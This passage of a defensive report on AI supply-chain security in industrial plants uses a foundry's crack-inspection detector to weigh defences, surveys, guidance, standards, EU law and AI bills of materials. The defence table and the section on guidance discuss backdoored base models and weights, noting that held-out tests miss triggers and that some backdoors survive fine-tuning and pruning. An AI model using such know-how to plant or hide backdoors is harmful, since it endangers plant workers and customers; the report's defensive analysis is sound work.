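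This works only if the interlock is independent. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton (unrelated to Nvidia's Triton server) to reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attack came to light when some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. The edge device should therefore have no way to change the safety controller's program, and a hard-wired switch is better still.

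Interlocks protect people and machines but do not stop a cracked housing from reaching a customer. To catch cracked housings, the foundry needs a quality check that doesn't use the detector. Pump housings are well suited to a pressure test, in which a machine fills each one with air, measures any leak and fails those that leak, regardless of any mark on them.

If testing every housing is too slow, testing a random sample still helps. Suppose an attacker gets two cracked housings a day past the detector, and the foundry tests a random 2 per cent of the housings that passed. The chance of catching at least one cracked housing over 30 working days is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or 70 per cent. By then about 60 cracked housings will have passed the detector, so the foundry also needs records of which customers received them.

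The PLC can also apply simple rules. It should send the housing to the reject bin if it receives no valid answer in time, and call an operator if the share of rejects suddenly doubles. These rules take little effort to add and work equally well against attacks and ordinary faults.

### Which defences cover which layers

Entries below are marked "measured" if an experiment or a documented incident supports them, and "reasoned" if they follow from how the defence works but have no published test.

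| Defence | Python packages | Container images | Base model | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Keeps out new malicious versions (measured) | Keeps out changed tags (reasoned); preserves old backdoors (measured) | Keeps out later changes (reasoned) | Keeps out swapped files (reasoned) |
| Waiting period | Avoids most known attacks, but not XZ-style ones (measured) | Avoids attacks that people find quickly (reasoned) | Helps against malicious files, not backdoors (reasoned) | Does not apply |
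| Mirror with approval | Stops name clashes (reasoned) | Keeps out unapproved images (reasoned) | Keeps out later changes and survives removal from the hub (reasoned) | Does not apply |
| Separate networks | Blocks theft and remote control (reasoned) | Blocks theft and remote control (reasoned) | No effect on a backdoor (reasoned) | No effect on a backdoor (reasoned) |
| Signature from the expected signer | Would have exposed two of four Ultralytics versions (measured) | Did not expose LiteLLM's October images (measured) | Stops swapped files, not a dishonest publisher (reasoned) | Stops swapped files (reasoned) |
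| SLSA level 3 | Blocks tampering between builds, not stolen accounts (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) | Cannot show honest training (reasoned) | Records the inputs (reasoned) |
| Rebuilding or comparing with the source | Exposed the change in LiteLLM's October package (measured) | Exposes a tampered build machine (reasoned) | Not practical (reasoned) | Sometimes possible for small models (reasoned) |
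| Least privilege | Limits what malware can reach (reasoned) | Same, unless the malware escapes (reasoned) | No effect on a backdoor (reasoned) | No effect on a backdoor (reasoned) |
| Held-out comparison | Little effect (reasoned) | Little effect (reasoned) | Misses triggers (measured) | Finds lost accuracy (reasoned); misses triggers (measured) |
| Side-by-side running | Little effect (reasoned) | Little effect (reasoned) | Finds triggers that the attacker uses during the trial (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) |
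| Interlocks and independent quality checks | Limit physical harm (reasoned) | Limit physical harm (reasoned) | Limit physical harm and bad products (reasoned) | Limit physical harm and bad products (reasoned) |

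## What plants do, and what guidance, law and contracts ask of them

Surveys suggest that many plants lack the records and monitoring needed for the defences above. These plants do much less than government agencies ask, but most of the agencies' guidance is voluntary. No public report seems to have traced physical harm in a plant to a compromised AI component, but few plants could have recognised such a case, and fewer would have published it.

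### What plants report about incidents

The SANS Institute, a company that sells security training, runs a yearly survey of people who protect industrial control systems (ICS) and OT. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) covers 330 respondents. Of these, 22 per cent confirmed at least one security incident in their ICS/OT environment in the previous 12 months, and about 23 per cent either didn't know or said company policy kept them from answering.

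The 2026 survey had 696 respondents. The results below come from *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) and *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026). The numbers in brackets are estimates of how many respondents each percentage represents.

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed an incident in the past 12 months | 22% (73) | 34% (237) |
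| Of those, said it affected safety | 8% (6) | 13% (31) |
| Of those, reported theft of intellectual property | 6% (4) | 31% (73) |

The rise in confirmed incidents is too large to be chance. But SANS doesn't survey a random sample, and its sample doubled in a year, so it may now include different kinds of plant. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) gives the increase as 1.7 times, although 34 divided by 22 is about 1.5. The evidence for a rise in safety effects is much weaker. Even if the true rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

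Christopher reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents in 2025 as other sites but roughly half the safety effects. This is weak evidence for regulation because these numbers are also small. The whole survey had about six safety cases, so the difference could be two cases against four.

Other surveys give higher figures. In October 2026 the security company Claroty reported in *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* that 58 per cent of 2,000 business and technology leaders had experienced an attack affecting operations within a year. Claroty asked different people a different question, so its figure doesn't contradict the 34 per cent from SANS. Claroty sells protection for cyber-physical systems and was one of seven vendors that sponsored the 2026 SANS survey.

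### Suppliers, remote access and updates

Hinton reports that only 20 per cent of respondents to a 2026 SANS survey had a fully functional programme for supply-chain cyber risk. Only 10 per cent said they could operate indefinitely if their main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow, while 58 per cent would shut down or be unable to operate within a year. A plant that depends this heavily on a vendor can't credibly threaten to leave if the vendor refuses to describe its software.

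Integrators often install updates remotely, which is another weak point. Half of the incidents in the 2025 survey involved unauthorised external access, and 31 per cent of respondents had no formal central list of their remote access points. The network behind those points is often poorly divided. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that OT devices often share segments with other business equipment.

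Good figures on patching delays are hard to find. TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026), based on a survey of 200 security executives, describes a "dangerously wide" gap between frequent patching and complete coverage. TXOne sells products meant to close that gap. Christopher reports that 19 per cent of incidents in 2025 took more than a month to remediate, but that figure measures recovery after an attack. Neither source measures how long a plant keeps running an AI container after someone has fixed a flaw in one of its packages.

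Plants often learn about flaws in bundled software from their automation supplier's security advisories. Siemens, for example, publishes advisories that list many flaws in open-source packages in the Linux subsystem of some S7-1500 controllers. These advisories cover what Siemens ships. If an integrator adds a vulnerable version of ONNX Runtime to its own AI package, Siemens has no particular reason to warn the plant, so the integrator has to do it. Advisories also mostly describe software vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, and a backdoor in a base model may never get one.

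### Why nobody can say whether a compromised model has caused harm

The SANS survey questions were very unlikely to reveal a compromised model. In 2025 respondents could choose "supply chain compromise", with third-party breaches and software tampering as examples, so a poisoned detector would have fallen into the same category as a stolen integrator password. The 2026 figure of 13 per cent for safety effects covers every kind of incident and does not separate out those involving AI.

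Many plants also lack the data for an investigation. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* gives figures from Dragos, which sells OT monitoring. Fewer than 10 per cent of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring, and 30 per cent of Dragos' cases in 2025 began with a "hunch" that something was wrong. In most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Among SANS respondents, who were better equipped, 49 per cent had detection tools made for OT, but only 10 per cent had full visibility at level 2, where the foundry's edge device sits.

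Network monitoring might catch a malicious package that contacts the internet, but it would not catch altered weights, because the detector would still send the same kinds of signals. To discover the alteration, the foundry would need the pictures, the detector's outputs, and the accepted and rejected housings, and someone would have to suspect the model rather than the lighting.

The absence of public cases proves little, as a rough calculation shows. If plants noticed one in five harmful cases, traced one in five of those to the AI component, and published one in four of those traced, only 1 per cent of cases would become public. With 100 real cases, there would still be a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none was public. These rates are guesses, but lower ones are plausible. Robert Lee, who heads Dragos, writes in the 2025 SANS report that disruptive OT incidents go "underreported in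 media and traditional sources".

A plant therefore shouldn't treat the lack of known cases as a measure of the risk, although none of this is evidence that such harm has happened.

### What the two guidance documents recommend

The joint OT guidance of December 2025 advises plant operators on understanding AI, deciding where to use it, governing it and keeping it safe. One part lists what they should demand from vendors. A second document, on the AI supply chain in general, comes from agencies in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They first published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026, according to TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*.

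| Layer | CISA and partners, for OT | NCSC-NZ and partners, for AI generally |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ask vendors where their models come from and where they host them | Use reputable sources and formats that hold only weights; check hashes and signatures |
| Plant data | Keep storage under the plant's control; limit what vendors may do with the data | Quarantine and test outside data; record where it came from |
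| Fine-tuned weights | Test away from production, if possible with real control hardware | Keep a register of approved versions and test each new one |
| Packages and containers | Request a software bill of materials | Scan and test the software; give it only the permissions it needs |
| Device and network | Push data out of the OT network instead of letting AI systems reach in | Require signed drivers and firmware; use separate management networks |
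| Running system | List all AI components, log inputs and outputs, and be able to go back to non-AI control | Monitor inputs and outputs for unusual behaviour |

CISA recommends that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as ordinary vulnerabilities. At the foundry, the integrator would then have to pass on a warning about the base model even if no package had a known flaw. CISA also wants the operator to be able to switch AI features off, and warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

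The advice to push data out of the OT network is sound, but it covers only outbound traffic. The foundry can send its pictures out without letting anyone in, but the retrained detector still has to come back into the network, and a poisoned update would enter the same way.

Experiments described earlier qualify some of the advice from NCSC-NZ. The agencies write that safe formats and loading settings "rarely have significant downsides", but PyTorch's restricted loader rejected 38 per cent of harmless models in one test. They suggest pruning, compression and fine-tuning to disrupt hidden changes in a model, and rightly claim only that this reduces some attacks. Backdoors designed with fine-tuning in mind survived it, and a backdoor partly recovered after pruning. The agencies also recommend reproducible builds, which can work for conversion and sometimes for fine-tuning a small detector, but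 hardly for a large base model.

Both documents are advice, and neither creates a legal duty.

### What IEC 62443 asks of each party

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Companies adopt it voluntarily, but many customers require it in their contracts. Its parts set out the work of the product supplier, the integrator and the operator, so it fits the foundry's arrangement well.

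| Part | Main audience | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 4-1 | Product supplier | A secure development process, including control of components from outside suppliers, handling of reported flaws, and updates |
| 4-2 | Product supplier | Technical functions in each component, such as user authentication and checks that software is unchanged |
| 2-4 | Integrator and maintenance firm | Secure installation, remote access, patching and backups |
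| 3-3 | Integrator | Technical functions of the complete control system |
| 3-2 | Operator, usually with the integrator | A risk assessment that divides the system into zones and sets a target security level for each |
| 2-1 | Operator | A security programme for the plant as a whole |

The security levels run from 1, which covers accidental misuse, to 4, which covers skilled attackers with extensive resources. If the foundry puts the edge device and the PLC in one zone and the business network in another, it has to decide which traffic may cross between the zones and how strongly to protect it.

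Parts 4-1 and 4-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and don't describe how to examine learned weights. An integrator can reasonably treat the base model as an outside component under part 4-1 and assess its risk. The required integrity checks would then detect a swapped file, but, like a signature, they wouldn't detect a backdoor that was already in the detector when the integrator approved it.

CISA notes that international AI standards mostly concern ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. It refers readers to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, including one on data supply chain security. An IEC 62443 certificate therefore helps show how a supplier works, but is weak evidence about the model in its product.

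### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software supplied in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It defines the *manufacturer* as whoever develops a product, or has someone develop it, and markets it under their own name. An integrator that sells the inspection system under its own name is therefore the manufacturer of the whole system, including the public base model and the sixteen Python packages. If the foundry built the system itself and used it only in its own plant, the foundry would not be a manufacturer under the act, because nobody would have placed the system on the market.

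Siemens remains the manufacturer of its edge platform. An integrator that sells an AI package for that platform is probably the manufacturer of the package, though that could depend on the contract and on whose name the customer sees.

The act treats open-source suppliers more gently:

- Developers who publish free software outside any commercial activity have no duties as manufacturers. This would cover a hobbyist who uploads a detector, but not necessarily a company that publishes one to help sell its services.
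- An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use can count as a *steward*. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with authorities, but authorities can't fine them under the act.
- Hosting files on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying them, so a model hub or PyPI doesn't become a distributor of everything its users upload.

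Whether a file of weights on its own is a product is debatable, because the act defines software as computer code. The question matters less once the integrator has built the weights into a product, since the security requirements apply to the whole product. The duties therefore fall mostly on the integrator, which has the contract with the foundry but often knows little about how someone else trained the base model.

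The act entered into force in December 2024, but most of its duties are still to come.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design, checks on components, and updates |

In December 2026, the integrator already has to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents but doesn't yet have to meet the design requirements. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about one, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification. The reporting duty also covers products sold before the act applied.

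The malicious LiteLLM release came out on 21 October, about six weeks after this duty began. An integrator that had supplied an EU plant with an assistant containing it would probably have had to report it, because introducing malicious code into a product is a severe incident under the act. An exploited backdoor in a detector would arguably have to be reported too, because the act describes a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and doesn't limit this to errors in code. But the reporting period starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and a manufacturer may never discover a well-hidden backdoor.

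From December 2027 the manufacturer must exercise due diligence over outside components, including open-source ones, and report any flaws it finds in them to their maintainers. It must provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. It must also keep a software bill of materials, which has to cover only the top-level dependencies. For the foundry's container, a minimal list could name the five requested packages and omit the other eleven. The act does not require the manufacturer to give customers the list, so a foundry that wants it should ask for it in the contract.

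### Machinery, the AI Act and product liability

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act probably don't apply to the foundry's detector, because it sorts castings and doesn't protect people. The act treats AI in machinery as *high-risk* when the AI is a safety component and the machine needs an assessment by an outside body. A model that stopped the pusher when it detected a hand could meet that test. Its provider would need risk management, logging and suitable training data, and have to protect the system against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components. Few legal texts address altered model behaviour so directly.

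The AI Act originally applied these rules to product safety components from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028, and lawmakers discussed regulating more of this area through the machinery rules instead. A supplier of AI safety functions should check the amended text rather than older summaries.

For a plant assistant, the relevant part of the EU AI Act is the rule that makers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on those models. This rule has applied since August 2025. Many openly published models are exempt, so an integrator that downloads one from a hub may get very little documentation.

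The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027. Machine makers will have to protect safety-related software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of interventions in that software. The maker of the foundry's reject station will therefore have to consider what happens if the edge device sends false signals. An independent interlock on the pusher is a fairly simple safeguard. Safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour will need an outside assessment.

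The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer even if the defect came from a component the manufacturer built in. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, so a claimant would turn to the integrator or the machine's maker. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes. If a backdoored detector let cracked housings through, a person hurt by a bursting pump might have a claim under the directive, but whether the foundry could recover its recall costs would depend on its contracts.

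### What goes into an AI bill of materials

An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI system. Officials have supported the idea since at least 2023, when CISA said that software bills of materials should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidelines on what such a list should contain. TechInformed names seven groups of fields: metadata, system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes familiar entries, such as identifiers, hashes, licences and dependencies, and newer ones, such as a model's lineage and the origin of its data.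 These fields supplement an ordinary software list rather than replace it, and CyberScoop notes that they are voluntary. In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), co-signed by 17 other agencies, updated the standard for the ordinary list.

Two formats are in common use. CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, added a component type for machine-learning models in version 1.5 in 2023. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. Both can record that one component derives from another. An integrator needs that record to connect the detector on the edge device to the download from the hub.

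A short list for the foundry might look like this. The details are invented, and the last column shows who would have to supply them.

| Group | Entry | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Third version of the list, dated 1 December 2026 | Integrator |
| System | Casting inspection; threshold 0.6; label 1 is "crack", label 2 is "gas pore"; one output signal to the PLC | Integrator and foundry |
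| Models | Base detector with its hub revision and hash; fine-tuned file with its hash and parent; converted ONNX file with its hash, parent and conversion settings | Integrator |
| Datasets | For the base detector, "street scenes and household objects", no hash; for fine-tuning, 4,000 pictures with a hash and the labelling firm's name | Publisher of the base model; foundry |
| Infrastructure | Digest of the base image; link to the software list with all sixteen packages; device type, driver and container toolkit versions | Integrator and device supplier |
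| Security | Signature on the converted file; scanner results; no internet access from the container | Integrator and foundry |
| Performance | Missed 9 of 300 cracked housings in the acceptance test | Integrator and foundry |

If the hub announced that this revision of the base detector was malicious, the integrator could search forty such lists and find every affected customer within minutes. It could do the same for a hijacked package. The list can't show that the base detector is free of backdoors, and its entry on the original training data only repeats the publisher's description.

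That entry will often be poor. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model descriptions on Hugging Face and found that authors filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation much less often than the section on training. Liu and Tsai checked the records for compressed language models and found none complete enough to repeat the compression. An integrator can generate the list of packages automatically, but no tool can recover facts about a model that its publisher never wrote down.

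### How contracts divide responsibility

The foundry has no contract with whoever uploaded the base model, and open-source licences normally disclaim all liability. The integrator and the foundry therefore have to divide the risk between themselves. If their contract doesn't mention it, a general limit on liability may apply, and that limit can be far below the cost of recalling several thousand pump housings.

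The law firm Foley & Lardner describes a case much like the foundry's in *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*. A vendor updates the model in an inspection tool, and the tool starts missing defects. Without records of the model, its data and its updates, the manufacturer can't tell ordinary drift from an attack. The firm recommends six kinds of contract terms. Applied to the foundry, they would have the integrator:

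- supply a bill of materials with an agreed minimum content
- document the model's origin, training, testing and known limitations
- update both records, and give notice before a material change reaches production
- vouch for their accuracy, report compromised components, and allow audits if wrong records contribute to a failure
- obtain the same information from its own suppliers
- provide records that the foundry can use in risk assessments and investigations.

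NCSC-NZ adds terms that restrict the use of the plant's data for training and keep the service running if the supplier has problems. These terms are sensible, although a law firm that drafts such contracts has a reason to recommend long ones. A small integrator can't realistically get promises from the maintainers of sixteen free packages or from an anonymous uploader, but it can promise to pin and check what it downloads, keep the records, and call the foundry when it learns of a problem.

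Suppliers and customers disagree about how much the records should reveal. CISA tells plants to demand "explicit details" of AI features. Vendors may object that their datasets and training methods are trade secrets, or that a full list of components would help an attacker choose a target. When a vendor can't disclose details directly, Foley suggests compromises such as depositing them with a third party, having an outside expert review them, or showing them only to a few people under strict confidentiality. The firm warns that a vendor's own statements may not be enough in court or in a forensic investigation.

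Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to disclosing training data but a weak one for most other items. Hashes, version numbers and the name of a public base model reveal little about how an integrator made its detector accurate. A public list could help attackers, but the foundry needs only a private copy. An integrator that refuses to share even these details may be protecting a secret, or it may never have kept the records.
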